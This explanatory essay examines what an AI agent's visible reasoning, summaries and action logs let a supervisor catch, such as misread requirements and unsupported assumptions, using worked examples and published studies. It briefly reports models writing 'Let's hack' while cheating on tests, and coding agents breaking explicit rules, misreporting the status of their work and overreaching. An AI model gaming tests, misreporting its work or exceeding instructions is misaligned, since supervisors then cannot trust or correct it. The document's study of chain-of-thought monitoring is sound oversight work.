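# Reading an AI agent's visible reasoning: what it shows a supervisor, and why attention to it fades

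## What a supervisor sees when an agent shows its reasoning

An AI agent is a language model that ordinary software runs in a loop until the task ends, using tools such as a file editor, a command line or a web browser. As they work, many agents display text about their reasoning, including how they interpret the task, what they plan and why they are taking the next step. The agent's supervisor, the person who gave it the task and answers for the result, can read that text. Sometimes it shows that the agent has misunderstood something while there is still time to correct it.

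A language model by itself only generates text. It acts by generating a tool call, a short structured passage that names a tool and its inputs. The surrounding software runs the tool and adds the result to the text in front of the model, which then continues. Anthropic's *Thinking*, the developer documentation on reasoning in Claude models, gives a simple example in which a user asks about the weather in Paris. The model reasons and calls a weather tool, the application runs the tool and returns the temperature, and the model writes its answer. Anthropic counts all of this as one turn, and a turn can contain many calls. Current Claude models also reason between calls, so a failed test or an unexpected file can change the next step.

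A supervisor can intervene before the agent's turn ends. According to OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*, a user can send a correction or a changed requirement while the model is working, and the system keeps the completed work and continues with the new instruction. A supervisor can also set a checkpoint, where somebody reads the work or the reasoning before the agent goes on. Either way, if somebody notices a mistake ten minutes into an hour-long run, the mistake wastes about ten minutes of work.

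### One task and three possible misunderstandings

Suppose the owner of a web shop in Toronto gives a coding agent this task: "Write a script that exports all of last month's orders to a spreadsheet for my accountant. Use our existing order service." The agent can go wrong in at least three ways.

The owner wants the file to include refunded orders as well as completed ones, because the accountant has to reconcile both. This is a requirement, something that must be true of the result for the supervisor to accept it. The owner meant the word "all" to convey it. An agent that reads "orders" as "completed sales" has misunderstood the requirement.

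Nobody has told the agent which time zone to use to determine when a month begins. If it picks Coordinated Universal Time (UTC), orders from the last evening of the month in Toronto end up in the wrong file. The choice of UTC is an assumption, meaning something the agent treats as true or chosen although neither the task nor anything it has observed establishes it.

Finally, the order service has a contract, which in software means what a component, interface or standard requires of its users and what it guarantees in return. This service requires a start date and an end date, and it returns at most 100 orders per call, plus a marker for fetching the next 100. An agent that assumes one call returns every order between the dates will write a script that passes a test on 40 orders but silently drops every order after the first 100 in a busy month.

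In all three cases the finished spreadsheet opens, has sensible columns and looks right. The reasoning may contain a few words that reveal the mistake, such as "fetch the completed orders" or "UTC for the month boundaries". The owner could correct any of these mistakes in a sentence, even without being able to read the code.

Agents routinely make assumptions, since no task description settles everything. OpenAI describes its GPT-6 Astra model as filling in routine gaps from context and asking a question when the answer could change the outcome, so the model has to judge which gaps are routine. OpenAI also says that Astra asks more often than earlier models did, and it offers developers ready-made instructions that tell the model to infer the user's intent and continue. An application with those instructions will probably ask less and assume more, and its users may not know that the developer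 chose this.

### The records a run leaves

A run of the export task can leave six kinds of record, and they do not all have the same author.

| Record | Author | What it would contain for the export task |
|---|---|---|
| Raw chain of thought | The agent's model | All the text the model generates while working towards an answer or action, abandoned attempts included |
| Reasoning summary | Usually a separate summarizing model | A shortened version of the chain of thought |
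| Running commentary | The agent's model, writing for the person watching | "Found the order service. Writing the export script next." |
| Plan | The agent's model, before it starts | The intended steps, sometimes for the supervisor to approve |
| Action log | The surrounding software | Each tool call, with its inputs and its result |
| Final report | The agent's model, at the end | A closing message about what the agent did |

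Visible reasoning is any part or summary of the chain of thought that the supervisor is shown, together with the agent's running commentary. A trace is the full displayed record of the run, with the plan, reasoning, actions and summaries in order.

The action log is the best evidence of what happened because the agent does not write it, but it is much weaker evidence of why. For the export task, it would show one call to the order service and none for the next page, and a reader who did not know about the limit of 100 would see nothing odd. The log can also omit the request that the work should be compared against. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, can send its event records to an outside monitoring system. OpenAI's *Advanced Configuration* lists the details sent with each event, including the model, the conversation and the approval settings, but Codex redacts the user's prompts by default.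 Someone who reviewed only that exported log would know what the agent did but not what the owner had asked for.

The model that writes a plan may not be the one that carries it out. Anthropic's *Model configuration* describes a setting in Claude Code, the company's coding agent, that uses the larger Opus model for planning and then switches to the smaller Sonnet model for execution. A supervisor who approves such a plan has checked Opus's interpretation of the task, but Sonnet could still misinterpret the plan. The final report is the record people are most likely to read, and its accuracy is a separate question.

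### What Claude, GPT and Gemini products display

None of the three companies shows outside users the raw chain of thought of its hosted models. They show at most a summary, and developers who build on the models often get no summary by default.

Anthropic says that no display setting returns the raw reasoning text. A developer who asks for summaries gets them from a different model than the one doing the work. Models up to Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 returned summaries by default. Current models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5, return an empty field by default, along with an encrypted copy of the full reasoning that the developer's software can pass back to the model but cannot read. Anthropic says the main benefit of leaving the text out is that the answer starts to appear sooner. It does not save money, since the customer still pays for the full reasoning.

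A third setting, in beta, hides the reasoning but returns what Anthropic calls progress updates, which are notes "written for the person watching the agent" on what the model has just found and what it will do next. In the documentation's example, the model reports that a retry path never refreshes an expired token and that it is about to edit the file to add the refresh. That is quite useful to a supervisor who knows the code. But the developer receives only a summary of each note, normally a sentence or two long, and the model can skip writing one. Anthropic adds that its models write fewer updates at higher effort settings and in long chains of tool calls, so supervisors get less commentary on the kind of job where they have most to follow.

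What the end user sees depends on the application. The Claude app puts the reasoning in an expandable section above the response. *Claude Code Configuration*, a reference on a personal website, reports that Claude Code has hidden thinking summaries by default since version 2.1.69 and that one setting brings them back. The same page warns that when the summaries are hidden, saved transcripts also lack the reasoning, so analysis tools can wrongly register a drop in how much the model reasons. The model may still have reasoned even if the display is empty. On Opus 5.5 and the Fable models, turning thinking off in Claude Code has no effect, according to Anthropic's *Settings reference*.

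OpenAI's arrangement is similar. Its guide *Reasoning models*, written around GPT-5.5, states that the company does not expose raw reasoning and that developers get a summary only if they ask for one. OpenAI's interface also labels the model's messages as commentary or final answer. Software that loses this label can mistake an interim remark for the finished result.

Codex shows more reasoning by default. OpenAI's *Sample Configuration* leaves reasoning displays on, and its *Configuration Reference* lists settings for concise summaries, detailed summaries or none. Another setting, off by default, shows raw reasoning "when available", which it is for gpt-oss, OpenAI's family of open-weight models that anyone can download and run. These models put their raw chain of thought in a separate channel. OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* explains how to process it and notes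 that the hosted models will not offer raw chains of thought for the time being.

Google likewise outputs only "thought summaries", and only if the developer requests them, according to documentation that covers models up to Gemini 3.8. The summaries can arrive in instalments while the model is still working. In the newer interface that Google's *Gemini thinking* describes, thought steps appear in time order beside the function calls they belong to, which makes it easier to match a reason to an action. Each step carries an encrypted record of the reasoning, but the readable summary is optional and may be empty, for instance if the model did little reasoning at that point.

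Outsiders can't easily judge how much a summary leaves out, but developers can get a rough idea from the bill, which shows how many tokens (words or pieces of words) the model used for reasoning. OpenAI puts the range at a few hundred to tens of thousands for a single response. A one-paragraph summary of ten thousand tokens has to leave out nearly everything. Anthropic states that its summaries preserve the key ideas, but half a sentence about UTC may not count as one, and the shop owner can't check whether the summary left it out.

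### The 2025 case for reading chains of thought

The best-known argument for reading an agent's visible reasoning comes from *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, July 2025), a position paper by about forty researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and elsewhere. They argued that AI systems that reason in human language offer an unusual opportunity, because others can check their chains of thought for "the intent to misbehave".

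Korbak and colleagues gave two reasons why this might work. The first, necessity, is that models have to write out their reasoning on some tasks. Nearly all current language models are transformers, which pass information up through a fixed stack of layers for each token they generate. A result that forms near the top of the stack can get back to the bottom only as a written token, which the model takes as input at the next step. A long enough series of dependent steps therefore has to run through the written chain of thought, which serves as working memory. This does not guarantee that people can understand the text, so the argument also relies on the habit of using ordinary language that models learn from their training data. The second reason, propensity, is that models often write out their reasoning even on tasks they could do without writing anything down.

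Developers rewarded reasoning models for their final answers and mostly left the chain of thought ungraded, so there was little direct pressure to make it look good. Models caught cheating in tests had therefore often written something as frank as "Let's hack" in their reasoning. Korbak and colleagues expected this openness to be fragile. Heavier training could make the text drift away from readable English, grading the chain directly could teach a model to write what graders like, and new architectures might not need written reasoning at all. They asked developers to measure monitorability, or how well a reader can tell from the available evidence what an agent is doing, and to weigh it when deciding whether to train or release a model. They made no recommendation on whether to show users the chain of thought. Showing it would let users report problems, but might also put companies under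 pressure to train the text to look safe.

An agent that honestly misreads "all orders" differs from the cases that worried Korbak and colleagues, and only part of their argument applies to it. Supervision is easier in one way, because the agent has no motive to hide the mistake. But the argument from necessity is much weaker, because reading "orders" as "completed sales" doesn't take a long series of steps. The misreading can happen at once and never appear in words, so the supervisor depends mostly on the agent's propensity to write out its reasoning even when it doesn't need to, which Korbak and colleagues called "not generally robust".

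The position paper also has a different reader in mind. Its monitor is an automated system that reads the chain of thought and flags suspicious passages, while the shop owner is a person reading a summary. The mistake the owner is looking for doesn't look suspicious either. "Fetch the completed orders" is a competent sentence, and it is wrong only because of what the accountant needs, which the owner knows and a general-purpose monitor probably doesn't. The closest example in the position paper is a passage on developers who read reasoning traces to find bugs in their own tests and tools. Google's documentation describes a more similar use. It advises developers who get an unexpected answer to study the thought summaries, see how the model broke down the task, and use that to correct it.

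The outlook for written reasoning has since become less certain. The *FMF Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, still called it a significant opportunity but warned that technical and commercial pressures could end that opportunity. By October, *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) reported that recent frontier models had become better at working without a chain of thought, which was already casting doubt on monitoring that relies on one. The paper's experiments suggest that developers can train models to keep their reasoning informative, but how long the gains survive further training is unknown.

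The same paper distinguishes three ways in which reading a chain of thought can fail, and they apply about as well to human readers as to automated ones. First, the text may lack the information. This is partly a matter of faithfulness, the degree to which written reasoning reflects what produced the model's answer or action. The shop owner's summary can also leave information out. Second, the text may contain the information in a form that the reader cannot follow. Third, the reader may draw the wrong conclusion from clear text. Human versions of this third failure include the vigilance decrement, in which people detect fewer rare signals the longer they watch for them, and overreliance, in which they accept an AI system's output when it is wrong.

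## Catching a misunderstood requirement

A supervisor catches a misunderstood requirement by comparing what they want with what the agent has written about it. The supervisor needs a definite intention and has to express it in the request, and the agent has to restate the request in words the supervisor can see. Once the supervisor notices a difference, they have to send a correction that the agent follows.

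Passi and Singh (2026), in *The Oversight Fallacy*, studied a computational biology lab that evaluates coding agents on ordinary research tasks. They use the term "goal-plan-execution gap" for the difference between what a user asks an agent to do and what the agent does. The agent turns the goal into a plan and the plan into actions, and it can go wrong at either step. An agent that misunderstands a requirement usually goes wrong at the first step, so it can carry out its plan perfectly and still deliver the wrong thing. The problem can also start earlier, if the supervisor's written request doesn't fully express what they intended.

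### "Active customers", step by step

Suppose a manager at a software company gives an agent this task: "Export our active customers to a spreadsheet. We're emailing them about the price change." The manager means everyone with a paid subscription. In its visible reasoning, the agent defines active customers as "accounts that have logged in this year."

The company has 1,000 paying customers, of whom 800 have logged in this year. Another 450 people have logged in on free accounts. The agent's spreadsheet therefore has 1,250 rows. It includes 450 people who pay nothing and leaves out 200 paying customers, who won't learn about the new price until they are charged.

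The whole requirement in the request depends on the word "active", which the manager didn't define because they saw only one meaning. The biology lab argued about a similar problem, which Passi and Singh describe as a choice between minimal and maximal prompts. A minimal prompt leaves the agent a lot of room to misinterpret the goal, while a maximal prompt makes the user spell out every important detail, which defeats the purpose of delegating. In one small trial at the lab, the agent did a little worse with the minimal prompt, but the maximal one used more tokens and so cost more. Longer requests probably help, but nobody can define every word, and it's hard to predict which one the agent will read differently.

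The agent's restatement of the request can show which word it misunderstood, but only if the agent rephrases that word. "I'll export the active customers" repeats "active" without defining it, so the manager can't compare the agent's definition with their own. The definition may appear in the full chain of thought but not in the summary, or only in the action log, as a filter on login date that a manager who doesn't read code would skip.

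If the line does reach the screen, the manager still has to stop and read it. In *When the Chain Breaks* (2026), a study of how people find errors in chains of thought, some participants examined the initial plan, others went to key assumptions or results, and one looked for repetition as a sign of trouble. Many found long chains overwhelming. A manager who reads only the outline of the plan (query the database, filter, export, check for duplicates) will find nothing wrong with it, and a sensible outline can even be falsely reassuring. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) found that people who accepted a wrong answer from a web-browsing agent often explained that its process had looked reasonable. The login line also looks reasonable, so to catch the misunderstanding the manager has to ask whether these are the people who should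 get the email.

The correction can also fail. If the manager writes "I meant the paying ones", the agent might add that condition to its existing one and export only customers who pay and have logged in. All 800 rows in that file would be correct, but the same 200 people would still be missing. A safer correction is "Active means they have a paid subscription now; ignore logins". The manager should then check the agent's next restatement to see whether the new definition has replaced the old one.

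### What the spreadsheet and a passing test would reveal

The finished spreadsheet contains some evidence of the mistake. A manager who knows that the company has about 1,000 subscribers might wonder why the file has 1,250 rows. Only 64% of the rows belong to paying customers, so looking up five random rows in the billing system would turn up at least one non-paying account about nine times out of ten. But nothing in the file would prompt the manager to do this, and checking rows would not reveal the 200 people missing from it.

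Tests may help even less. An agent that has defined "active" by logins will probably write tests that check whether every row has a login date in this year, no customer appears twice, and the row count equals the number of matching accounts. These tests all pass because they compare the execution with the plan, and the mistake is in the plan. A useful test would check that the file includes a customer who pays but hasn't logged in since last year. Somebody has to think of the difference between paying and logging in before they can write that test, and the line in the reasoning could give the manager the idea.

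The reasoning has a different weakness. The manager can see the agent's definition before the export runs, when it is easiest to correct, but can't tell from it whether the agent then did the export properly. Passi and Singh describe a case in which an agent had a reasonable goal but used the wrong method. The lab asked it to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and with it off. By the lab's norms, the agent should have averaged the speeds for each fly and then averaged across the flies. Instead, it used a single fly to stand in for the whole group. That fly's speeds happened to be close to the group average, so the results fell within the benchmark's tolerance and would have passed on output alone. The team discovered the problem when they reviewed how the agent had reached its result, which the lead researcher called "numerically right but methodologically wrong".

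Passi and Singh doubt that chains of thought make good audit records, because they are long and often incomplete or inaccurate. These flaws are a serious problem for anyone who wants to reconstruct everything an agent did. They matter less to a manager who has spotted the wrong definition of "active" and can correct it without a complete account. But if the manager has found nothing wrong in the reasoning and wants to conclude that the agent understood, the flaws matter a good deal.

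In *How Web Research Agents Interpret User Priorities*, Sharma and Suchdev (2026) show an undefined word changing a result. They had two research agents, one built on an OpenAI model and one on an Anthropic model, compare Microsoft and Alphabet as businesses. Some prompts asked for special attention to long-term growth potential or long-term resilience, without defining either. Neither agent asked what the priority meant in any of the 36 runs. Of the 24 reports with a stated priority, 21 focused on it, so most would have passed a check on whether the agent had followed the instruction. But when the priority was growth, the agents judged it differently. In the reports that ranked the companies, the OpenAI agent weighed growth against risk or predictability and favoured Microsoft, while the Anthropic agent judged growth by its pace and favoured Alphabet. An investor could get the wrong recommendation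 even if every figure in the report were correct. The study is small, with six runs per agent and prompt, and it examined searches and reports, so it can't settle whether the agents' reasoning would have revealed their criteria sooner.

### Misread intent in 20,574 coding sessions

The best evidence on misread requests in everyday work comes from coding. In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) analysed 20,574 sessions from 1,639 repositories, recorded between September 2024 and April 2026 by developers who had made their logs public. They counted a misalignment only if the developer made it visible by correcting the agent or objecting, and they included only departures from what the developer had told the agent to do or had meant.

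A language model, GPT-5.4, read each session as a whole, because an objection in the eighth message may make sense only alongside an instruction in the third. It wrote a record of each breakdown, with quotations from the log. A second pass removed every record that the quotations did not support, leaving 16,118 of 29,896. Two experts checked 200 of the remaining records and judged 93% of them genuine. The model also labelled each breakdown by form and cause, and the researchers checked a sample of its labels against their own. They ended up with seven main forms.

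| Form of misalignment | What the agent did | Share of episodes |
|---|---|---|
| Constraint violation | Broke an explicit rule from the developer | 38.33% |
| Misread intent | Acted on a wrong interpretation of the request | 26.95% |
| Inaccurate self-reporting | Misreported the status of its own work | 22.58% |
| Faulty implementation | Wrote incorrect code | 17.82% |
| Wrong diagnosis | Misread the code or the state of the system | 11.56% |
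| Overreach | Did more than the developer had asked | 10.20% |
| Execution error | Ran malformed commands or tool calls | 2.87% |

The shares add up to more than 100% because an episode can have several labels.

In cases of misread intent, the category that includes the "active customers" example, the agent typically filled a gap in the request with something plausible. It rarely got the request completely wrong. Tang and colleagues traced the misreading in 44.10% of these episodes to a request that was ambiguous or left out something important. In one session, a developer asked whether a page of trending memes could have pagination. The agent built infinite scroll, and the developer had to ask how to get to the next page. The agent had revealed its interpretation in the message before, where it proposed to "handle pagination and make it scrollable". A developer who noticed the word "scrollable"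 could have asked for page buttons instead.

Across all seven forms, the developer lost only effort and trust in 90.50% of episodes. Another 8.44% caused damage that was easy to reverse, and just 11 episodes caused damage that was hard to undo. But these were coding sessions, where version control makes it easy to undo an edit, whereas the manager can't take back an email about prices from 450 people who shouldn't have received it.

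The study also gives some reason to worry about corrections. Constraint violations were the most common form, and 73.68% of them happened because the agent failed to follow an instruction it had clearly received. It could fail to follow a correction in the same way. The logs showed a fix in only 9.33% of episodes, and 91.49% of those fixes came after the developer pushed back. That last figure is partly a result of the method, since an episode counted only if it included an objection or correction.

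The method also means that 26.95% is a share of the trouble that developers noticed and mentioned, not the rate at which agents misread requests. If a developer quietly fixed the code or never noticed the mistake, the episode isn't in the data. The "active customers" export would be missing too, unless the manager found the error and complained to the agent. Tang and colleagues did not measure how often the agent's reasoning had revealed a misreading before the developer objected, so the pagination case can't show how common such chances to catch one early are.

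### Turning a general worry into the right check

Developers can miss an agent's mistake even when they look at its work. For *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) first interviewed 12 regular users of AI. Several described staying busy with an agent, approving actions and asking for fixes, without thinking much about what it was producing. The researchers then ran a controlled study in which 36 people each completed six short Python tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, failed the supplied checks in two, and had a silent defect in the other two, meaning that it broke a requirement but passed the checks. The researchers had warned participants that the checks covered only basic functionality, and let them reopen the full list of requirements at any time.

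In one task, the code had to total each member's charges and subtract refunds. The silent defect was that it ignored the refunds. Rerunning the supplied example or testing with a cancelled charge wouldn't necessarily reveal this. A test with a charge and an equal refund would, because the total should be zero.

The researchers traced how far participants got in the 71 silent-defect tasks with usable results.

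| What the participant did | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Checked beyond the supplied checks | 65 |
| Checked a risk connected to the task's requirements | 40 |
| Produced evidence that exposed the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect from that evidence | 30 |
| Fixed the defect after recognising it this way | 26 |

Participants fixed two more defects by other routes, which makes 28 out of 71, or 39%.

The most common failure was checking something that wasn't relevant. Nearly everyone did more than the minimum, but many reran an existing example or asked the agent to check its own code without saying what to look for. One participant had copied the instructions to the agent and "asked it to handle edge cases", without naming one. That participant suspected that something could go wrong but never devised a check that could fail. Another participant noticed that the supplied example didn't cover a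 requirement to ignore letter case, tested that requirement separately and found the defect. In five tasks, participants had output that exposed the defect but didn't see what it meant.

Participants' confidence was not a reliable sign that they had caught the defect. In 79% of the tasks where it remained in the code, they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. The time they spent was more informative, averaging 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the defect and 5.8 on those where they missed it. They also caught more defects in the second round of three tasks than in the first (51.4% against 27.8%), mainly because they targeted their checks better and understood the results better. The defects varied a lot in difficulty. Nine of the 12 participants fixed the refund error, but only one fixed an error that merged back-to-back classes into one booking,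 so the overall figure depends heavily on which defects the researchers chose.

For the manager, a note that "active" might be ambiguous would be a general worry. A specific check would be to find one paying customer who hasn't logged in this year and see whether that person is in the file. A supervisor has one advantage over these participants because the intention is their own, so they don't have to learn it from a stranger's brief. But they usually have no written list to go back to either.

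### Experiments with and without visible reasoning

Dissanayake and colleagues did not test whether seeing the agent's reasoning helped. None of the experiments described here makes the obvious comparison, which is to show the reasoning to one group of supervisors, hide it from another, and count how many misread requirements each group catches.

Lim, Shin and Hong (2026) came closest to testing this in *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* They showed 50 participants answers to arithmetic, factual and logic problems in six formats. One format gave the answer directly, one was a plain step-by-step chain of thought, and the others added structure such as a plan or a series of subproblems. The researchers planted one error, either a wrong calculation or a false premise, in some of the solutions. Participants located the error 95.5% of the time in the plain chain of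 thought and 60.0% of the time in the direct-answer format.

The comparison behind this apparently large benefit is weak. Participants had to point to the step that contained the error, and Lim and colleagues acknowledge that this procedure doesn't suit a format with hardly any steps. More structure didn't reliably help. Participants liked the plan-based format best overall, yet they located only 57.1% of the errors in it and raised false alarms on 19.2% of the correct solutions, against 7.7% for the plain chain. An agent's plan may be similarly pleasant to read without being the best place to find its mistakes. The planted errors also differ from the manager's case, because participants could check them against the problem in front of them or an earlier step, whereas the manager has to check "logged in this year" against a meaning that isn't on the screen.

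Readers seem to have particular trouble noticing omissions. In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) asked 800 people to each judge one chain of thought about whether the behaviour in a picture and a short text was morally acceptable. Participants flagged an error in 69.0% of the chains that contained a contradiction but in only 39.4% of those that left out an important step. They also flagged 15.5% of the sound chains, so the first two figures overstate how well they detected errors. Confident wording made them less likely to flag an error. The login line is somewhat like an omission, because it contradicts nothing else but doesn't mention payment. All the participants saw reasoning, so the study can't show what they would have caught without it. The same limitation applies to *Improving LLM Interpretability with User-Centric Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026), which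 compared two styles of written reasoning on maths problems.

In *Human-AI Chain-of-Thought*, Conklin and North (2026) plan a more direct test that compares ordinary chat, chat with raw reasoning and a workspace that organises the reasoning. Participants will look for assumptions and decide whether to accept answers, some of which will be wrong. There are no results yet. The researchers plan to measure decisions separately from people's impressions, which is important because in earlier work they cite, by Fernandes and colleagues, people gave more favourable ratings but performed no better. Until somebody runs an experiment on misread requirements, the argument for reading the reasoning to catch them rests on cases like the pagination request and on the explanation of how reading it reveals the mistake.

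### When the supervisor's own criteria change

So far the manager has known exactly what "active" means, but real supervisors often work it out as they go. Shankar and colleagues use the term "criteria drift" for the way people's standards change as they interact with a model's outputs, according to *Data-Prompt Co-Evolution* (2025). To measure this drift in people who rate AI-generated ideas, *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation* (2025) recommends including some of the same ideas in every round.

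In the first of Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' studies, 12 employees of a large technology company used a web-browsing agent called Magentic-UI. Several changed their goal after seeing part or all of the result. Some wanted extra dishes once they had seen a menu, and others wanted the output in a different format from the one they had requested. One task was to find all the tuna appetizers on a recipe site. A participant noticed that the agent had returned only five of the six and decided that five was "probably good enough". The result didn't satisfy the written request, but it met the standard the participant held at the end. Participants also wanted the agent to ask more clarifying questions, preferably all in one interruption.

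Tang and colleagues note that developers often change direction when they see what an agent has produced. This makes misunderstandings harder to count, because a developer who has changed their mind can sound a lot like one whose agent misread the request. Some episodes labelled as misread intent may be changes of mind, and a log won't always show which.

It also complicates the comparison the manager has to make. On reading "accounts that have logged in this year", the manager might think this list is better than the one they had in mind, because people who never log in won't read the email anyway. That could be a sensible change, or it could be a mistake that the manager talks themselves into because the agent has offered a ready-made definition. Here it would be a mistake, since a customer who never logs in still pays the new price. If the manager had written down "everyone who will pay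 the new price" before reading, perhaps in a separate list of requirements, they could at least see that they were about to change the requirement and decide whether they meant to.

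## Catching assumptions the agent has no support for

An agent can understand every requirement and still get the answer wrong, because it also needs facts and choices that the request doesn't contain. If it doesn't find them, it has to make assumptions, and the supervisor has to ask where those came from.

### Why agents fill gaps instead of asking

*The EPIC Framework for Spec-Driven Development* (2026) gives the example of a vague request to make a database query "fast". A colleague would probably ask how fast, under what workload, and how to check the result. A coding agent may instead choose its own answers and return code that looks finished. By then it is hard to tell which assumptions came from the developer and which from the agent.

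Agents do sometimes ask clarifying questions. *PersonaCUABench* (2026) tested agents operating a computer for simulated users who left some requirements unsaid. On tasks that involved finding information, only GPT-6 Astra (23.0%) and Claude Opus 5.5 (11.8%) asked a clarifying question in more than 5% of cases. When a question on these tasks concerned an unsaid requirement, the agent went on to meet that requirement in only 10 of 33 cases. In one typical failure, the agent asked which year the user meant and the simulated users answered 2025 or 2026, but the website had data for 2024.

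Questions also take up the supervisor's time. In *From topology-optimization brief to solver-checked release* (2026), a study of agents that set up engineering design problems from written briefs, letting the agents ask questions corrected all six remaining misreadings, but they also asked 45 questions about briefs that already stated everything. So agents have to fill some gaps themselves, and the supervisor has to find the few assumptions that could spoil the result.

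### Four kinds of assumption in one family outing

In one task, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues asked users of a web-browsing agent to find out how much a family would save at the Seattle Aquarium by buying annual passes instead of daily tickets. The family has two adults and two children, aged five and two, and plans to visit four times in a year.

Suppose a weekday ticket costs $40 for an adult and $30 for a child, children under four get in free, and an annual pass costs $100 for an adult and $70 for a child. One visit then costs the family $110, and four visits cost $440. Passes cost the family $270, so buying them saves $170. To reach that figure, the agent has to settle several things the request leaves open, which it can do in four ways.

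An agent can make a default choice, picking one of several reasonable options without an instruction to do so. The aquarium might charge $8 more per ticket on weekends, or offer Washington residents a lower price of $30 for an adult and $22 for a child. An agent that uses the ordinary weekday price has assumed that the family will visit on a weekday and doesn't qualify for the resident price.

It can estimate missing data. If the agent can't find the child's ticket price, it might use half the adult price, which gives $20.

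An agent can rely on an unchecked belief about its environment, which includes the websites, files and systems it works with and the rules they follow. For example, it might believe that a two-year-old needs a ticket and a pass. One tool call could often check such a belief, but agents don't always make it. *ACCORD* (2026) examined failures of an agent built on GPT-5-mini in two simulated environments. In 8 of 30 failures in one and 11 of 30 in the other, the agent had acted without first getting the information it needed. It treated looking things up as optional when it was already confident.

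Finally, the agent can carry over a conclusion from its own earlier work. If the family next asks about six visits, the agent may reuse the $20 ticket price from its first answer and may no longer call it an estimate.

| What the agent assumes | Kind of assumption | Saving it reports | Correct saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visits fall on weekdays, but the family only goes at weekends | Default choice | $170 | $266 |
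| The family lives outside Washington, but it lives in Seattle | Default choice | $170 | $58 |
| A child's ticket costs $20 | Estimate for missing data | $130 | $170 |
| The two-year-old has to pay | Belief about the environment | $220 | $170 |
| A child's ticket costs $20, as in the first answer (six visits) | Conclusion carried over | $330 | $390 |

Each row changes one assumption, but several can be false at once. A Seattle family that only goes at weekends would save $154, which is close to the $170 the agent reports because the errors from the two false assumptions nearly cancel out. A plausible total is therefore weak evidence that the assumptions behind it are right. The error from the carried-over price also grows, from $40 the first time to $60 the second.

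### Testing an assumption for support

Some assumptions are easy to spot because the agent writes "assuming", "typically" or "approximately", or says that it couldn't find something, as in "The child price isn't listed, so I'll use half the adult price." Others are harder to spot because the agent states them as facts, as it would if it wrote only "Child ticket: $20" for the same guess. It helps to check whether the text gives a source for every figure and every reason that follows "since" or "because".

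The supervisor can then check which instruction or observation supports the assumption. An instruction is something the supervisor wrote, and an observation is something a tool returned, which the action log can confirm. If the agent assumes a ticket costs $20 but no page in the log shows that price, the assumption has no support, however confidently the agent states it. The agent's own earlier statements don't count as support, since the mistake may have begun there. An observation can also support less than the agent needs. For example, a page that lists only weekday prices doesn't show what a weekend visit costs.

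The reader then asks whether the result would change if the assumption were false, which is easiest to find out by trying another plausible value. Raising the child's ticket from $20 to $30 raises the saving by $40. That matters to a family that wants the exact figure, but not to one that is only deciding whether to buy the passes, since they are worth buying in every row of the table. But if the family lives in Seattle and makes only three visits, daily tickets cost $246, which is $24 less than the passes. The reader therefore needs to check residency and the number of visits for that decision.

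An assumption without support may still be true. The test only identifies which assumptions are worth a minute of the supervisor's time. The supervisor can then supply the missing fact, tell the agent to look it up, or ask for two answers, one if the assumption is true and one if it is false.

### What 12 people noticed in the aquarium task

In the first of their three studies, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues asked 12 people to use Magentic-UI, the web-browsing agent from the tuna appetizer example, to run three tasks at the same time: the aquarium question, the appetizer search and adding a pizza to an online shopping cart. Participants could read the trace, look through screenshots, watch the browser live and take it over. Excluding attempts that ran out of time or hit technical problems, participants and the agent together got the pizza wrong in one of nine attempts, the appetizers in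 five of ten and the aquarium question in ten of twelve.

The most common problem with the aquarium question was the youth price. In six attempts, the agent couldn't find it and estimated it instead. Only three participants noticed, and none of them worked out the correct answer, which still required finding the actual price.

Even fewer people noticed the assumption about residency. Two participants realised that the agent had priced the visit for people from outside Washington, one because Magentic-UI had prompted them and the other because they happened to be watching at the right moment. Both then asked for resident prices, but the agent didn't manage to satisfy both requests. Three participants noticed that the aquarium's prices changed from day to day, and they differed on whether to use the average price, the highest price, or weekend prices only. The agent couldn't have looked up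 the right choice, because it depended on the participant.

The researchers accepted the agent's default choices unless a participant had specified something else, so none of the ten wrong answers was wrong merely because the agent had assumed a non-resident family or a particular day. A real family whose circumstances didn't match those assumptions might have found more of the answers wrong.

The study was small, and the researchers had picked tasks that sometimes went wrong. The participants were new to Magentic-UI, had three jobs to follow at once, and would not be paying for the tickets. Some looked mainly at the final result. Others had doubts but didn't pursue them. One saw that the agent wasn't on the official website and said "I'm just gonna trust it". We therefore can't infer from the results how many assumptions a careful reader could catch, but people who are supposed to be checking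 can miss assumptions shown on their screens. This is partly why the team's two later studies tried listing assumptions separately.

### Assumptions the agent never writes down

The support test works on assumptions that are in the text, and agents differ in how many they write down. *AgentHabit* (Song, Yang and colleagues, 2026) ran 18 models on 86 everyday tasks and examined what each one did when it lacked information. An agent could ask and wait for a reply, or answer and ask at the same time. It could also proceed and either state its assumptions or treat them as established facts, or it could leave out the part of the task that depended on the missing information without saying so.

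Most GPT and Claude models tended to state their assumptions, although some smaller versions did so less. Qwen and Google models more often left them unstated. As Song and colleagues point out, somebody who relies on public transport might follow a travel plan and book a place to stay before discovering that the plan assumes a car. The users in this study were simulated, and a language model labelled the behaviour, agreeing with the majority of human labellers about 84% of the time. The broad differences between model families are probably real, but a model's usual behaviour doesn't guarantee what it will do in a particular run.

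Unstated assumptions are common in code too. *AssumptionMiner* (2026) defines implicit assumptions as design choices that the prompt never stated and the model never reports to the developer. In its example, one ambiguous prompt leads to five such assumptions, including how the program stores passwords and what it does after a failure. The developer can find them only by reviewing the code.

Showing more of the agent's reasoning can help when a summary has left out an assumption, but not when the agent never noticed it was making one. For example, if an agent takes the first adult price on a page without considering that residents might pay less, its complete chain of thought will contain nothing about residency. A supervisor who sees no stated assumptions in a trace therefore can't tell whether the agent made none that mattered or overlooked the ones it made.

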